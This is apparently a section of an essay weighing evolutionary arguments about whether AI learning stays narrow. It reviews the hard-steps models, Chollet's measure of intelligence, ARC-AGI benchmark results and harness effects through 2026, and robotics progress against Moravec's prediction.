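- The wormlike ancestor already had neurons. Perhaps neurons were very hard to evolve, or that creature's nervous system was unusually easy to build on. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the animals' common ancestor already had.
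- An octopus's or crow's intelligence may work in a way that can't grow into ours, much as a chess program can't become a good doctor.
- No other lineage has reached human level, so the step from crow to human could be the improbable one.

In slides from a talk on the subject, Shulman gives similar options but adds that human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. The lack of a second human-level species is weak evidence against this, because the first such species may prevent others from appearing, and humans have already caused many extinctions.

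The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the time intelligence usually takes to evolve has no connection to the lifetime of the Sun, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, intelligent life would probably have appeared on Earth long before we did. It is therefore probably much longer, and we were lucky. The argument assumes that we start out very unsure how long intelligence usually takes to evolve.

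The economist Robin Hanson used timing to limit how many lucky steps there could have been. He imagines people who have one hour to open several locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. Some of the locks would normally take much longer than an hour. Among the people who succeed, these hard locks all take about the same time on average, whether they would normally take ten hours or a million years. The times at which they open are spread roughly evenly over the hour. Earth will probably stay habitable for about another 1.1 billion years, so humans appeared after about 80% of the available time. If $n$ hard steps fall at random within that time, the probability that all of them come in the first 80% is

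$$0.8^n$$

The probability is 21% for seven steps and about one in five billion for a hundred, so luck is very unlikely to have helped evolution at hundreds of separate points. Similar reasoning suggests that at most one hard step happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But the model limits only the number of hard steps, and even one could be improbable enough to make a rerun of evolution hopeless.

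Evolution's luck matters much less to an engineer who can copy the result. Even if evolution needed $10^{1000}$ attempts to produce people who write books, the engineer can train a model on those books.

### Which process does a training run resemble?

A training run could take the place of evolution, of one person's lifetime, or of something in between. Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* compares the speeds of these processes. At a conservative two changes per second, a brain changes about 1.2 billion times in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection changes the genome once. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Humans pass some of it on through culture, and even if they pass on only one part in 10,000, culture would move about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. This estimate assumes that one change to a brain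 carries as much information as one generation of selection, though Pope thinks it probably carries more.

Pope argues that machine learning is organised differently from evolution, in which billions of steps of learning come between changes to the design and everything learned is then lost. Companies put most of their computation into one large model and try out different designs mainly on small ones. OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, and Pope doubts that all the tuning took as much computation as the final run. A training run is therefore more like one very long lifetime that starts with a library of human culture.

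By that standard machines aren't short of computation, since Grok 4's training used about 500 times as much as a human brain does in 32 years. Cotra gave even odds that, if a lifetime is the right anchor, a thousand times a lifetime's computation, or $10^{27}$ operations, would be enough for a transformative model. Nesov's guess for 2026 is slightly above that. But she was sceptical of this anchor, partly because babies may be born with priors that a model would have to make up for lacking.

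Another of her anchors falls between a lifetime and the whole of evolution. It assumes that engineers have to search for a good learner, that they can describe it with about as many numbers as the human genome has bytes, and that each trial lasts as long as a generation. Her median estimate for this is $3 \times 10^{33}$ operations, about six million times what training Grok 4 took. In 2020 she doubted that researchers knew how to design such a compact description.

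Pope's comparison explains why engineers don't need evolution's resources to give a machine what people learn within a lifetime or from one another, but not where the ability to learn it came from. Kanzi the bonobo grew up among people, and his brain presumably went through billions of changes too, but he followed commands no better than a toddler. Some of the difference must be genetic. In the six million years since the human and bonobo lineages split, or about 300,000 generations of twenty years, selection could have added less than 40 kilobytes at 1 bit per generation. Sexual reproduction raises that limit, but whatever changed may still be short enough for engineers to write down if they knew what it was.

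## How general have learning systems become, and where are they weakest?

The argument from evolution predicts that learning machines will stay narrow. This prediction fitted most systems of 2019 reasonably well but fits those of 2026 badly, although they are still much better at some things than others.

### From one game to any task in a prompt

Samuel's program could learn only checkers, because the features he gave it described a checkers board. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program learned 49 games with one learning rule and one set of settings. But DeepMind trained a new network for each game, and a network that had mastered *Breakout* was no help with *Space Invaders*. AlphaZero likewise used one algorithm to learn chess, shogi and Go, but with a separate network for each.

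DeepMind's Gato (2022), a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, used a single set of weights to play Atari games, describe pictures, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It got at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks. However, it had trained on all of these tasks, mostly by imitating recordings of specialised programs, so the results show breadth but not an ability to learn new tasks quickly.

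GPT-3 had come closer to that two years earlier. Its developers made up a word, "Gigamuru", told the model that a Gigamuru was a Japanese musical instrument, and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote about a Gigamuru that the narrator had got from an uncle and loved to play at home. It did this without any change to its weights. Pretraining had apparently worked as a kind of meta-learning, perhaps because documents often introduce something and then use it.

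Since then, users have been able to describe in a prompt a task that the developers never thought of, and quite often the model can do it. But it is hard to know how new the task is to a model trained on much of the internet.

### A measure of learning instead of skill

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, tried to solve this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a high score on a task shows little about intelligence, because developers can always buy skill with built-in knowledge or more training data. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. Leaving out some weights, his formula is

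$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far the solution that works on new cases departs from the shortest one that fits the training cases. Priors are how much of the solution the learner contains at the start, and experience is how much relevant information it receives while learning. Suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 6, and both start with priors of 1, but one needs 2 units of experience and the other needs 29. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives scores of 2 and 0.2. A learner that already contained most of the solution would also score low, however well it performed.

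This is close to what we need for the dispute about evolution, because it separates what a learner starts with from how well it learns. But Chollet defined these quantities using Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute, and nobody knows how to measure a person's priors either. His practical answer was a set of puzzles called ARC, for which the only useful priors are supposed to be the ones everybody has.

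The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the original puzzles and their successors. Each puzzle in the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every enclosed shape with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume core knowledge, such as that objects persist and that a point can be inside or outside a shape, but no knowledge of words or cultural symbols. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

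This fixes the prior knowledge a solver needs, but a person who has played hundreds of puzzle games, or a model trained on millions of similar grids, starts with much more than core knowledge.

### The record on ARC

| Test | Date | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | end of 2024 (competition) | 55.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | 92.5% |
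| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026, standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026, provider's harness | 99.9% |

The winner of the 2020 competition searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Ordinary language models did badly for years, even as they got much larger. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, reported that the best competition score had risen from 33% to 55.5% within a year. Test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the few examples in the puzzle before it answers, was one of the methods responsible. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, came next.

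ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles, which take people about five minutes each. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 had the best score in May 2025, at 3.0%, and treats scores below 5% as probably noise. Fourteen months later, the best systems scored 92.5%.

It isn't clear how much of this progress came from better learning. The foundation believes that developers' models had trained on a great deal of ARC-like data, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's colour codes, with 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the codes or ARC. A developer could also have a model invent millions of puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. In Chollet's formula this adds to the experience in the denominator, so a model could reach 92.5% this way without becoming any more intelligent by his measure.

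Language models may also have done badly because they received the grids as rows of numbers. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), Keya Hu and colleagues treated each puzzle as a task of turning one picture into another. They trained a vision transformer only on ARC data, adjusted it to each new puzzle with test-time training, and got 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1, which was competitive with leading language models that are vastly larger. The result supports the view that suitable priors about images can replace a lot of data. It also weakens the case that low ARC scores show poor reasoning, since people would probably do much worse too if they had to solve the puzzles from lists of numbers. But perception can't be the whole explanation, because language models later got very high scores without being redesigned this way.

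### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few buttons or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. The designers left out keys, doors and everything else whose meaning a player would have to learn from culture. Such clues helped people most in some of Dubey and colleagues' experiments. The designers also checked that a program pressing buttons at random for a million steps wouldn't get past any level after the introductory one.

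For each level, the foundation compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed. It tested about 500 members of the public and used the median among those who completed the level. When ARC Prize (2026) announced the benchmark in March, it claimed that humans score 100% and leading AI systems 0.26%. The 0.26% was the best system's score, which the foundation's paper later raised to 0.50%. The 100% means that people can solve every game, not that a typical person gets full marks for efficiency. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

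### Why one model has two scores

OpenAI was puzzled that its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, since the model could finish commercial video games. The company found that the official harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can remember, discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves.

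OpenAI changed both things by keeping the reasoning and having the model summarise the record when it got too long, instead of losing the beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much text. These are the company's own tests, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found the same pattern with a newer model in September. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, where it could carry forward only notes it chose to write, and 99.9% on a "provider adapter" that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Even with its reasoning setting turned off, Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter, well above its best result on the standard harness.

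ARC Prize keeps both scores because the standard harness treats every company's model alike, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developers designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although these came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for a few months.

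The adapter's score seems at least as relevant to whether machines can learn new things quickly, since nobody would test a person's ability to learn a game by erasing her thoughts after each move. But a general learner should also be able to decide for itself what to write down, and on the standard harness Astra was clearly worse at this than at playing.

### Does this count as learning like a person?

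On the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines could finish the games. It now reports that leading models either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people. Astra kept notes on each game in a compact code of its own, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the next steps of its plan.

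This result is the best evidence so far against the conclusion that learning machines will stay narrow. The foundation designed the games to require the priors that Spelke attributes to infants, and to be unlike existing games. A model without evolved circuits for objects or agents learned the games' rules from less interaction than most people needed. It must have acquired suitable expectations during training, or found a way to do without them.

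The comparison still favours the machine in one way, because it counts only actions in the game and a model can think for any length of time between moves. ARC Prize spent about \$17,000 to \$26,000 on each run at maximum effort, while people in the study cost about \$13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Patel would say that Astra saved a few hundred key presses but needed many lifetimes of text to do it. Nobody knows how much relevant experience its training contained, so the result also doesn't show that Astra is a more efficient learner in Chollet's full sense.

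The games are also small, closed worlds that behave the same way every time. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested people may look back on Astra as the model with which artificial general intelligence arrived. ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress but doesn't claim it is generally intelligent. It had said before anyone did well on ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence.

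### Moravec's prediction

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that the order in which tasks are difficult for machines would be roughly the reverse of the order for people. In a passage that Zador quotes, he calls deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", resting on a billion years of experience in perceiving and moving. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It seems difficult because we're bad at it, while picking up a cup seems easy because evolution made us good at it. Machines should therefore lag furthest behind people in abilities that have been evolving the longest, such as perception and movement.

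Mathematics fits the prediction very well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and the company credits Sol with settling the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. Progress in programming is less complete. On the coding test FrontierSWE v2, Astra scored 65.5% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 55.0%, according to Google figures reported in ASCII's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か グーグル「Gemini 4 Argon」AstraやOpus 5.5超えるベンチマークも*.

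Zador concluded from Moravec's argument that engineers should first aim for the intelligence of a mouse, after which human intelligence might be "only a small step away". Machines instead learned to prove theorems before they could move like a mouse. But they learned from people's writing, so this shows only that a machine can skip mouse-level intelligence if it has such writing to learn from.

### What robots can do with a dishwasher

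In 2019 Zador wrote that nobody could make a machine that could build a nest, stalk prey or load a dishwasher. The dishwasher is no longer a good example, because in September 2025 the company Figure published a video of its humanoid robot loading one, using a neural network that had also learned to fold towels and sort parcels. The company's video shows that the robot can do the task, but not how often it fails or how it copes with an unfamiliar kitchen. The lack of a nest-building robot is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few people would pay for one.

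In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, although it still made mistakes. Only about 400 hours of its training data came from mobile robots working in homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as other kinds of robot and pictures from the web. Training first on such varied data is much the same strategy as pretraining a language model.

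In November 2025 the company described a later model that also learned from its own practice and from people's corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this added training more than doubled the amount of work the model completed and roughly halved its failures.

Independent tests gave weaker results. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge gave entrants 50 long household tasks in simulation, with 10,000 human demonstrations to learn from. The winning team scored about 26%, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks. That same autumn, Sutskever told Patel that robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of simulated training, but that teaching one a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person learns it "seems very out of reach". These results date from 2025 and may well understate what robots can do by the end of 2026, since the initial results on ARC-AGI-3 were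 overturned within six months.

### Is evolution the reason robots lag?

Evolutionary age doesn't explain the difficulty, because machines are good at some ancient skills. Vision is hundreds of millions of years old, yet networks have recognised objects in photographs well for a decade. In 2023 a drone called Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots, using its own camera and a network trained mostly in simulation. It had to react within fractions of a second, which is the kind of skill Moravec had in mind. But Swift had practised for one particular track, whereas loading a dishwasher involves thousands of kinds of object that can slip, stack or break.

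The obvious difference between flying a drone and washing dishes is that engineers can simulate the drone accurately and score every attempt automatically, while wet plates and soft sponges are much harder to simulate. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate any field in which they have enough background knowledge and an exact way to check answers. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions, but housework meets neither, because people write little about how they move their fingers and no program can easily check whether a kitchen is clean.

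Robots have much less training data than language models. Physical Intelligence trained its first general model, in 2024, on about 10,000 hours of robot data. By the estimate of waking time used earlier for the retina, a child is awake for that long in just over two years. A language model may get 50,000 childhoods' worth of language. It would be surprising if a system trained on these amounts of data were as good at physical tasks as at language.

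This explanation overlaps with Moravec's, because the skills that evolution gave people are also the ones they rarely write down. But the two imply different outcomes once data become plentiful. In November 2025 the company Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours of robot manipulation data, which is about 58 years of waking life. If robots with that much experience still handle objects less well than a five-year-old, then the amount of data alone won't explain the difference, and inherited priors or a better learning rule become more likely explanations.

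Hardware is another possible cause. The skin on the palm side of a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, while many robots have two-fingered grippers with little or no sense of touch. Engineers can test whether hardware is to blame, because they collect much of their training data by having people operate the robots remotely. If a person can load the dishwasher through the robot's cameras and grippers, the hardware is good enough for that task and the problem is in how the robot is controlled. But people work more slowly and clumsily this way than with their own hands, so hardware probably explains some of the gap.

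Latency, the delay between seeing something and acting on it, is another weakness. Google DeepMind's largest RT-2 model, from 2023, could choose an action only one to three times a second. Even at the faster rate, a dropped glass would fall about half a metre before the robot could respond. Figure's system reduces the delay by using a large network that runs 7 to 9 times a second to direct a small one that runs 200 times a second. ARC-AGI-3 waits for the player between moves, so it doesn't test the abilities that Moravec expected to be hardest for machines.

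Without good priors, OpenAI's robot hand needed about 13,000 years of simulated practice to learn to turn a Rubik's Cube with its fingers in 2019. An ordinary program worked out which turns to make, and the hand still managed the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time. A person who has never seen a cube can turn its faces straight away. Some of that ability must come from years of handling other things, but dexterity is one of the more plausible places for a strong evolved prior.

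### Where generality is still partial

Leading models perform unevenly even on tasks that involve no physical skill. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Argon and Astra the same score, 53, on an index that combines many tests. But Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* cites the same company's hallucination rates of 15% for Argon and 54% for Astra. Artificial Analysis has defined this rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't right. So when Astra can't answer a question correctly, it makes up an answer about half the time. A model can evidently learn an unfamiliar game faster than most people and still be bad at recognizing when it doesn't have the right answer.

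Scores can also depend on the kind of test. In late October 2026 the company changed its index to include many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, an article in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, reports that another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, came top, while the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of per cent overnight. A change of method can lower scores for many reasons, but when some developers' models drop much more than others', it suggests that part of their apparent ability was limited to familiar kinds of question.

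*ARC-AGI-3* goes further and argues that the models' reasoning is tied to what they know, whereas human reasoning isn't. The claim about people is too strong, because human reasoning also depends on familiar content, though perhaps less than a model's does. Most people answer incorrectly when asked which of four cards they must turn over to check an abstract rule about letters and numbers. In a 1982 experiment, nearly three quarters answered correctly when the same kind of rule was about who may drink beer.

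A clearer difference is that developers normally freeze a model's weights before they release it. The model can still learn within a task, as Astra did, and save notes for later, but a long day's work doesn't improve its sense of the job the way it would a new employee's. Sutskever emphasises this missing ability, which is called continual learning. The harness results partly support him, because the same model did far worse when it had to rely on its own notes. They also show that poor memory explained some of what looked like an inability to learn.

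Sutskever's broadest claim, made in November 2025, is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His example is a programming assistant that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He suspects that companies choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on, which would explain why models score so highly and still fail at ordinary work. Astra's later results have made the claim out of date for small, self-contained worlds, provided the model has a usable memory and its developers hadn't trained it on very similar games.

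Current benchmark results don't show how well learning systems generalize to work that takes months and has no clear criterion for success. One test would be to give a model and a new graduate the same unfamiliar job, let both learn from colleagues' comments for six months, and see which improves more. ARC Prize is now considering how to measure open-ended innovation, which would be a step toward such a test.
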